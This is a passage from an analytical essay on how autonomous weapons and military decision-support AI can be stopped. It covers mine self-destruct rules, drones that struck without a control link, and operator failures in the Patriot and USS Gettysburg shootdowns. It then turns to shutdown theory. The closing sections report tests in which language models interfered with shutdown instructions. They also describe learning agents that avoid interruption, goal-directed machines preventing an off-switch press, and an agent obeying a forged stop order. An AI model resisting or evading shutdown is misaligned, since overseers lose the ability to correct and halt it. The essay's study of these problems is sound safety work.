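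The rules for land mines are more exact. The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot spare civilians. For anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery or rockets, the protocol allows no more than 10 percent to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, and up to 10 could still work after 120 days.

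Manufacturers meet the stricter figure with a backup called self-deactivation, in which a part that the mine needs, such as its battery, permanently runs out. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in no more than one of every hundred mines that did not destroy themselves if the figure is to be met. The backup does not depend on any part working. A flat battery may prevent a mine from destroying itself, but the mine also can't explode when someone steps on it. Time-limited permission has the same advantage, because the weapon stops if the transmitter breaks.

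The protocol is looser about remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. They need a mechanism of this kind only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no failure rate or number of days for them. States had trouble agreeing on stricter rules. In 2006, a negotiating paper held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed the "active life" of such mines among the most controversial issues.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need no timer if they are inside a marked and fenced area that troops keep under watch. The troops must clear the mines before leaving, but the protocol excuses them if enemy action drives them out and makes clearance impossible. Live mines with no timer can therefore stay in the ground with nobody watching them. A rule that accepted human supervision of a drone as a substitute for a time limit would have the same gap, because an enemy could jam the supervisors' link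 to the drone.

Drones probably also need a lower failure rate than self-destructing mines, because a drone that fails to disarm may keep searching for targets, while a mine that fails to destroy itself stays in one place and people can fence off the area. American test ranges would not accept a rocket's destruct system that failed one time in ten.

### Weapons built without a link

The discussion so far assumes that the weapon has a communications link. Two cases reported in 2026 involve drones that attacked without one.

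The earlier attack took place near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine around mid-2024 but became public only on June 10, 2026. Ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck Russian soldiers without further human input, according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

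Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and a drone maker has a commercial reason to publicise one. His account has some support. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024. That may be the same event. It also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

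The later case has better physical evidence. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, its operators had sent it to the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. Tom's Hardware adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. It flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them.

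The investigators were Ukrainian and so belonged to one side in the war, but several findings support the same conclusion. The drone had no antennas for remote control. Its computing module was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, a small computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. The module alone is weak evidence of autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone could carry one too. But without antennas for remote control, no order to stop could have reached the drone, even in perfect radio conditions.

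A link might have saved the three people by letting a pilot with a clear picture steer around the building, but jamming might have cut off the picture at that moment. Without a link, only the defenders could stop the drone after launch. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

Militaries want weapons that work without a control link because a drone that needs one is useless wherever the enemy can jam the signal. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Links also endanger the operators. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to an elite Russian drone unit, and another lost most of its launch sites, antennas and vehicles. Wounded soldiers there wait one to three days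 for evacuation. A drone that needs no link after launch lets its crew leave at once, and an enemy cannot send it a forged command. Commanders also fear falling behind adversaries who, a British defence official told the Financial Times, "won't care about having a human in the loop".

These reasons are serious, but they support some designs much better than others. Small Wars Journal points out that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, and that the Chasiv Yar test was new because it let the drones choose whom to kill. If a person picks a vehicle and the drone guides itself through the last few seconds of jamming, it still reaches a target that a human has judged. Jamming doesn't by itself justify sending a drone to search a district for anything that looks like a vehicle.

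The main objection is that nobody can call off the attack after launch. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 percent chance of an event in the target area that would make the commander call off the attack, such as a ceasefire, the arrival of civilians or an advance by friendly troops. The chance that the attack should no longer go ahead is then about 2 percent for a two-minute flight and about 70 percent for a two-hour search.

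A weapon with no receiver can still carry a timer. Limiting the search to half an hour would reduce that 70 percent to about 26 percent. But the timer doesn't adjust to events, so a drone with 25 minutes left when a ceasefire begins will keep searching until the time runs out.

Giving the drone a receiver but no transmitter would address some of the military's concerns. The drone could listen for a recall without revealing its position, and its operators would need to transmit only if they wanted to stop it. Jamming might block the recall, but the drone could still receive it during gaps in the jamming. The receiver would add some weight and cost, and would need protection against forged recalls. These drawbacks seem minor for a drone that flies for an hour, but if the flight lasts only two minutes, the operators might never have time to send a recall.

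*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, calls for continuous monitoring of autonomous weapons and reliable ways to intervene and deactivate them. Without a link, operators can neither monitor a drone in flight nor stop it. They can only withhold the next launch, and to decide whether to do that, they need to know what the last drone did. Such drones may leave no video or operator logs, as Small Wars Journal notes. A crew could send a reconnaissance drone to inspect each strike before launching again, but that would give the enemy time to take cover. If the crew launches six drones together, as the Russians appear to have done at Zaporizhzhia, it will learn what the first one did too late to stop the others.

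## How people at the controls fail to stop in time

Even with a valid key and a clear link, a stop order can come too late because someone has to decide to send it. In the earlier example of a battery with a 50-second stop time, the crew spent 35 seconds noticing the fault and deciding what to do. Real crews have taken minutes, and some never noticed the fault.

### Why supervisors miss faults or hesitate

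Watching a reliable machine is dull. If a system misidentifies an aircraft once in every 1,000 hours, and an operator spends 400 hours a year at the console (both illustrative figures), that operator will see a misidentification about once every two and a half years. Looking away does no harm the rest of the time, so operators gradually come to believe that it is safe.

An operator can also have too many tracks to check in time. Suppose that checking one track properly takes five seconds, and that the system fires 60 seconds after it labels a track hostile. An operator with ten tracks can check each one every 50 seconds, which is soon enough to catch any wrong label before the launch. With 40 tracks, the operator can check each one only every 200 seconds, and so has a 30 percent chance of checking a wrongly labelled track in time. The operator could start with the most dangerous tracks, but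 if the software ranks them, the operator is relying on the same system that needs checking.

An operator who notices a fault may still hesitate to stop the system during an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who lets it shoot down a friendly aircraft has only failed to act, while one who stops it and lets a missile through has caused harm by acting. The same bias should favour caution when a human is in the loop, because the operator must then approve each shot.

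Commanders may also worry about their careers. According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know*, a commander who follows their own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who follows an AI recommendation can say that they used the most advanced tool available.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to make errors of omission, failing to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, acting on the system's wrong advice. Either error can keep a crew from stopping the system in time. The crew may let a faulty battery keep firing because no warning light came on, or may fire at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile.

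Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. In 1988, for example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

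Improving a system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old system makes 10 errors in 1,000 engagements and its crew catches 8, so 2 get through. A new system makes only 5 errors in the same number of engagements, but its crew has grown to trust it and catches 2, so 3 get through.

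Many writers on military AI assume that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. Two recent experiments give some reason to doubt this.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched the quality of the algorithm's advice.

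The researchers think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that people became more familiar with AI between the two surveys. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a few bonus points in a course, and those who volunteered may have been unusually careful or interested. They took a median of 12 minutes to complete it and faced no risk while doing so.

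*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes research by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a decision-support system used for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study.

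This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a faulty system, because they could trust software less than a human analyst and still approve too many of its mistakes. Neither experiment reproduced an eight-hour watch or the pace of twelve thousand targets a week, conditions in which attention is most likely to fail. Defense One (2026) reports less encouraging results from civilians. In a study at Wharton, an American business school, people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong.

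### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One night in March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it electronically and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

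A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and criticised the broad criteria Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, so the crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting. But their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The supposed missile was heading for them, so they had reason to think that waiting might kill them.

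The Army then put its Patriot launchers on standby, but on April 2 another unit saw what looked like a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, without intending to fire. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The target was an American F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The officer could have prevented this by switching the battery to manual before lifting the standby, but the crew apparently did not connect the two settings in time.

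The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This suited a war with heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 2,000 (an illustrative rate), it would have given about 20 false missile warnings, more than twice the number of missiles it engaged. At that rate, crews would have been right to doubt most missile warnings, even from a very accurate system.

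### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters in the Red Sea after mistaking the first for a cruise missile. The Houthis had been attacking the ships that night, and the fighters were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

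TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's inquiry, says that the cruiser ran the carrier strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Its identification system and Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had both failed repeatedly. The people on watch did not know that the identification system was down. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning.

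Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was out that night from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later, the ship's crew believed every friendly aircraft had landed, and their system labelled the two returning jets "unknown".

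Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., apparently Greenwich time. At 11:25, the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on the track that the crew had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

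| Moment | Possible stop | Who could have given it | Why it did not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weeks before | Tighter rules on firing until the identification system worked | The ship's captain or the strike group | Reports of the faults did not travel properly up the chain of command |
| The change of shift | A warning that "unknown" might mean "friendly" | The outgoing shift | The new shift did not know about the fault |
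| Before the first launch | A spoken objection | Anyone in the ship's command centre | The crew expected no friendly aircraft and trusted the display |
| Between the launches | An order to cease fire | The ship's captain or the battle watch captain | There was about a minute, and confusion over what the ship was firing at |
| After the second launch | The same order | The same two officers | Information about friendly fire spread, but nobody turned it into an order |

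An order given in the last three minutes of that delay would have come too late for both jets. It could still have protected a third Super Hornet, which the crew targeted but did not fire on.

It is unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile. The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated before impact", which might mean someone on the ship aborted it. The other accounts describe the pilot accelerating, the missile's motor burning out, and a near miss.

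Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the wider crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. Following the display did not protect the captain's career, contrary to what the Modern War Institute's argument would predict. Blaming him seems fair, because other information on the ship indicated that the jets were friendly, but he depended on his team to bring it to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", a Navy term for insisting on an objection until the person in charge deals with it.

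An operator may have had such an objection. The Station HYPO blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* gives an unconfirmed account of someone who reported what he knew by pressing a button instead of speaking, and whose report got stuck in the ship's computer. If that account is right, he may well have thought he had warned the captain.

### When a warning justifies a stop

The threshold in the earlier example of a disputed track follows from a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, *H* the harm of leaving a faulty system on, and *L* the harm of stopping a sound one. Leaving the system on leads to an expected harm of *pH*, and stopping it leads to (1 − *p*)*L*. Stopping is therefore better when

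*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

On a quiet day near an airport, *L* might be 5 and *H* 95 on a common scale of harm, which gives a threshold of 5 percent. During a real attack, *L* might be 90 and *H* 10, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. If a warning means there is a 40 percent chance of a fault, the operator should stop the system on the quiet day but not during the attack.

The same warning is also less likely to indicate a real error during an attack, when a smaller share of "hostile" labels are wrong. Suppose the warning is 20 times as likely to appear when a label is wrong as when it is right. If half of all "hostile" labels are wrong on a quiet day, a label that triggers the warning has a 95 percent chance of being wrong. If only 2 percent are wrong during an attack, that chance is 29 percent.

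A crew that ignores a warning in battle may therefore be making the right decision, but they can also misjudge the numbers. They can easily imagine a missile hitting their ship and may forget that other ships or a last-ditch gun could still shoot it down, which would make *L* smaller. They may also fail to update *p*. By the time a pilot had told the strike group to stop shooting and friendly symbols had appeared on the track, the chance that Gettysburg was firing at its own side was surely above 90 percent, so the high wartime threshold cannot explain the minutes of silence that followed.

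In the best-known case of someone rejecting a false warning, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre on September 26, 1983, when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov later said the odds that the alarm was real had seemed about even. At even odds, it is better to dismiss a warning if believing a false one would do more harm than doubting a true one. That was probably so here, since believing a false warning could have started a nuclear war, while doubting a real attack would have left Soviet leaders some minutes less to respond.

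Petrov's case is weak evidence that a human will catch the machine's mistake, though people sometimes cite it as proof. One success in one attempt is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5 percent. Petrov himself thought that his colleagues, whose training was more strictly military, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the alarm went no further because he happened to be on duty.

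### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

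According to CNN's anonymous sources, whose account Ynetnews retells in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

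Officials stopped this operation by declining to act on the system's output, which is how people usually stop a decision-support system. They had more time than Gettysburg's crew. A ship travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves only 30 kilometres during an hour's delay, and aircraft can easily find it again. If *L* is 1 for that delay and *H* is 99 for a possible clash with China, the threshold is 1 percent. Almost any doubt would have justified a check before the aircraft took off, so the error got much further than it should have.

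A raw chatbot answer might have made a reader suspicious, but the formatted report looked like any other. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. It matters whether a routine check or one person's suspicion prompted the second look, because only a routine check is likely to catch the next error. One source said this error was not an isolated case.

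Cancelling the boarding did not stop the chatbot or remove the report from recipients' computers. Fully stopping a decision-support system requires finding everyone who has its mistaken output and telling them it is wrong. This is easy when a paper file lists the recipients, but much harder if other software has already copied the claim into its own summaries.

A correction may also fail to reach the people who need it. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange data. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing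 campaign blame people for the strike. On either account, a person who approved the target without seeing the note had no reason to withhold approval.

Software can hide alternatives in the same way. If it has already filtered out other plausible targets, even a sceptical commander will not know there was a choice to make. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one.

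### Training, displays and pauses

The main argument for better training is what went wrong without it. The Patriot crew had not practised recognising false alarms, and Gettysburg had trained too little with its strike group. The West Point results suggest that education can improve people's trust in software, but they do not show how quickly an officer would stop a weapon in combat. The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. It would need to measure stop times before and after the training to know whether these initiatives work.

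Drills in stopping the system could provide those measurements. During an exercise, an instructor could secretly give a friendly aircraft a hostile label and measure how long it took someone to order the crew to hold fire. Instructors could also vary who had the evidence, so that a junior operator sometimes had to persuade the captain. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that seeing the system fail occasionally would keep crews alert. But if one label in five is false in training and one in a thousand in war, crews may learn to halt sound systems. Instructors can reduce this risk by mixing these drills with many ordinary ones and telling crews the real error rate.

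Better displays would have helped Gettysburg more directly. "Unknown" can mean that an aircraft did not respond to an identification query, that no query was sent, or that the query equipment is broken. Only the first is much reason for suspicion. A display could show which applies and how old the information is. The new shift would then have seen the fault without being told. The Navy found that the software problem affecting identification existed across its fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system since the shootdown.

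Adding explanations to a display is less certain to help. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept the software's recommendations. That reduces false stops if the recommendations are sound, but a detailed explanation could also persuade people to accept a wrong target. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship became more convincing when it appeared in a proper report. An explanation is more useful for deciding whether to stop if it includes the evidence against the recommendation or lets the person check the original source.

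A ten-second hold that anyone may trigger, like the one suggested earlier for a disputed track, changes the decision more than training or displays do, because it lowers *L*. If stopping a sound battery for the rest of a raid has an *L* of 90, a ten-second hold might have an *L* of 2. With *H* at 10, the threshold falls from 90 percent to about 17 percent. An operator who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a track is friendly should then call for a hold, even during an attack.

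The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late that night for the call to help. The second launch came at most about a minute after the first, so a hold within about half a minute of the first might have prevented it. To save the first jet, someone would have had to doubt the label before the ship fired. Crews are more likely to say the word that early if their captain has thanked the last person who used it mistakenly.

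## Whether the machine has reason to wait for a stop order

Even when a crew member calls for a hold in time, the machine still has to stop. A simple controller follows fixed rules, such as firing when a track meets its criteria, and it halts when someone cuts its power or opens its firing circuit. A system that plans towards a goal may respond differently, because it compares possible actions by how well each would serve the goal, and being halted may count as failure.

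### Which military systems plan

Software that plans a route will treat a halt as an obstacle only if it also represents the possibility that someone will stop it and can take some action that changes the chance of a stop.

Public accounts of older weapons such as Patriot, the Harpy and the CAPTOR mine do not suggest that they weigh whether to wait for a stop order. These weapons react to whatever meets their set criteria. Investigators' findings on the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia likewise suggest software that only recognises objects and steers.

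This is weak evidence about military systems in general, because armed forces publish little about how their software chooses actions. The reports about the Chasiv Yar drones would fit either kind of system. Decision-support tools built on language models are more likely to be planners, since some of these models now carry out long tasks using files and other programs. But even the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship has not been publicly identified.

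In tests, some language models have interfered with shutdown instructions. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of seven current models complied fully in every scenario. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad warns against inferring too much from such tests. The most comprehensive one he examines included no task in which continuing would do significant harm.

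### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch working. Their game has one machine, one person and one decision. The machine moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which gives the person no say.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows the action or switches the machine off.

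The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know how good the action would be. Suppose a battery's software is deciding whether to fire at a track. Firing is worth +10 if the track is hostile and −10 if it is friendly, and the software puts the chance that it is hostile at 0.7 (all illustrative figures). If the person always judges correctly, the choices are worth:

- act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
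- switch off: 0
- wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better than acting by 3, the expected harm that the person prevents. The paper proves that when the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

The gain from waiting depends on the machine's uncertainty. If the machine were certain that the track was hostile, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, and the slightest chance of a mistaken veto would make acting better. The gain also depends on the person responding to the facts. Someone who halted half of all actions at random would make waiting worth only 2, because the halts would have no connection to whether the track was hostile.

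### What delay and error do to the gain

The person in the original game answers at no cost. To see what time pressure does, let waiting cost *c*, and let the person make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the track is hostile or friendly. The person then allows a good shot with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 3*e* − *c* = 7 − 10*e* − *c*

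| Situation (illustrative) | Error rate *e* | Cost of delay *c* | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, no delay | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Careful judge with time to spare | 5% | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Perfect judge, costly delay | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Poor judge, no delay | 30% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rushed judge during a raid | 20% | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The delay term is an addition to the original game, although later models include similar penalties. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study repeated decisions and assume that deferring to a person lowers the machine's payoff. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a penalty for asking and analyses the case where the person responds one round late.

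Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error in the original paper, but they assume that people err more often when less is at stake. That assumption may underestimate errors by crews in combat, who can make their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of error, including the flat error rate used here.

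Time pressure weakens the machine's incentive to wait because each second of delay reduces the payoff more and a hurried person makes more mistakes. Giving the person longer to think reduces errors but adds delay. Suppose a person who answers instantly is guessing and errs 50 percent of the time, and that the error rate falls by a factor of *e* ≈ 2.72 with every ten seconds of thought. If each second of delay reduces the payoff by 0.05, the best wait is about 23 seconds, which is better than acting at once by about 1.35. If each second reduces it by 0.2, even the best wait, about 9 seconds, is worse than acting at once by about 0.8, so no deadline the designer could set would make waiting worthwhile.

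The 30 percent threshold in the table equals the machine's own chance of being wrong. When a right shot gains as much as a wrong shot loses, as here, waiting helps only if the person errs less often than the machine would. If the software were 95 percent confident that the track was hostile, a perfect judge would add only 0.5, and a judge who erred 5 percent of the time would add nothing. Acting without a less accurate judge is reasonable if that confidence is justified, but if the software is actually wrong 30 percent of the time, it will bypass people who would have corrected it.

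Designers cannot solve this by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. If the software put the chance of a hostile track at 50 percent when it was really 70 percent, it would have more reason to wait. But when nobody was available to answer, it would rate firing and switching itself off equally, and could give up an action worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such losses grow when the machine has more actions to choose from.

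If the person approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so any delay makes acting the better choice. Crews who approve recommendations without scrutiny therefore remove the machine's reason to ask them.

A machine may not have reason to wait every time, even if the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that must run some code to delete files. The assistant can see which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the person knows which version is running. If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is compatible, and the pair do worse than if the assistant sometimes acts by itself. An air-defence battery's software and its commander could be in the same position if only the software has the radar data and only the commander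 has the flight schedule.

The assumption of a single decision also matters. A machine switched off in the first round loses everything it could have done or learned later. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which tests the assumptions behind the result, points out that a one-round game leaves out this loss. A battery in a long raid would face it each time it was stopped.

### Learning from interruptions

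A machine that keeps learning while people interrupt it can also learn to avoid being stopped, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot reason to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in. A drone that kept learning during exercises might similarly learn to avoid the part of a range where safety officers tend to halt it.

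Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if repeated stops leave no lasting bias, so that it eventually behaves as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat a stop as a temporary override of the machine's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether stops bias what the machine learns depends on its learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of each step by assuming that the best available action comes next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually comes next and needs a small modification to be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test problems for learning systems, notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, are also not safely interruptible as they stand.

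The proof for machines that are still learning requires the machine to keep exploring. Early on, a press of the button must therefore sometimes have no effect, which would worry a weapon's crew, although the chance that it works rises towards certainty. A force could avoid this by finishing the training in simulation and fixing the software before deployment, but the weapon could not then adapt to new enemy tactics until the next update.

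### The shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first two conditions are easy to meet for a machine with no goals, but difficult for one that pursues goals competently.

Thornley's first theorem covers machines that have consistent preferences, plan ahead and don't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. If such a machine can influence the button, it will try to prevent the press when it prefers what it expects from staying on, and to cause the press when it prefers what it expects from being off. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient machine will give up more to influence the button. Patience might therefore make a weapon better at waiting for a target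 but also harder to stop.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A person who asks a machine to shut down gives it evidence that carrying on would do harm, and a machine that gives weight to human preferences should take that evidence into account. The Off-Switch Game uses the same reasoning. Thorstad's objection is fairly persuasive for existential catastrophe, his subject, because even a small chance of an enormous loss is a strong reason to stop.

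It is less reassuring for a battery. In the earlier example, the software put the chance that a track was hostile at 70 percent. If the commander orders a stop, and commanders give the wrong order 20 percent of the time, that chance falls to 37 percent and the software should hold fire. If they are wrong 40 percent of the time, it falls only to 61 percent, and software that treated the order purely as evidence would keep firing. Armed forces expect subordinates to obey a valid cease-fire order even when they think it mistaken, and would presumably want the same from a machine.

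To guarantee that a machine obeys a stop order, the designer has to rank obedience first and let the machine compare other goals only among the options that obey. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that a penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task to give the same guarantee. Ranking obedience first makes authentication more important, because the machine would give a forged order the same priority as a real one. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

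Another proposal is to train machines to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple simulated agents to choose short and long runs equally often while performing as well as possible within each. The training succeeded, but Thorstad argues that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose a surveillance drone could inspect two sites on a short flight or ten on a long one. If it chose each equally often, it would average six. A commander would want it to take the long flight unless someone called it back.

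### A stop outside the machine's reach

The main reply to these problems is that a stop should not depend on the machine's incentives at all. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces researcher Ryan Carey's response to the Off-Switch Game, argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, verified module to work correctly, even if the machine's goals are wrong.

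Perez explains why this is possible for language models. A model only produces output, and a separate program with its own accounts and permissions turns that output into action. People can revoke the program's permissions or cut its connection whatever the model produces. They could likewise revoke a targeting tool's permission to send tasks to units. On a missile battery, the crew could open a switch in the firing circuit by hand. The software could still calculate that it should fire, but no missile would launch. Test ranges already apply this principle to a rocket's destruct system.

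This reply seems right for weapons, but it works only if the switch is independent of the targeting software. A permission that the software can restore for itself does not meet that condition, and neither does a breaker that the software controls. Engineers would have to check the switch's independence again after every update, since connecting two systems for convenience could remove it.

Cutting the power also has to stop everything the system has set in motion. *Human Control* (2023) treats the decision to obey as separate from the shutdown, and counts a system as shut down only when any subagents (programs acting for it) have stopped too. If a planning tool had already sent tasks to twenty drones, all twenty could carry on after it lost power. Missiles in flight and the need for a safe state remain problems here too.

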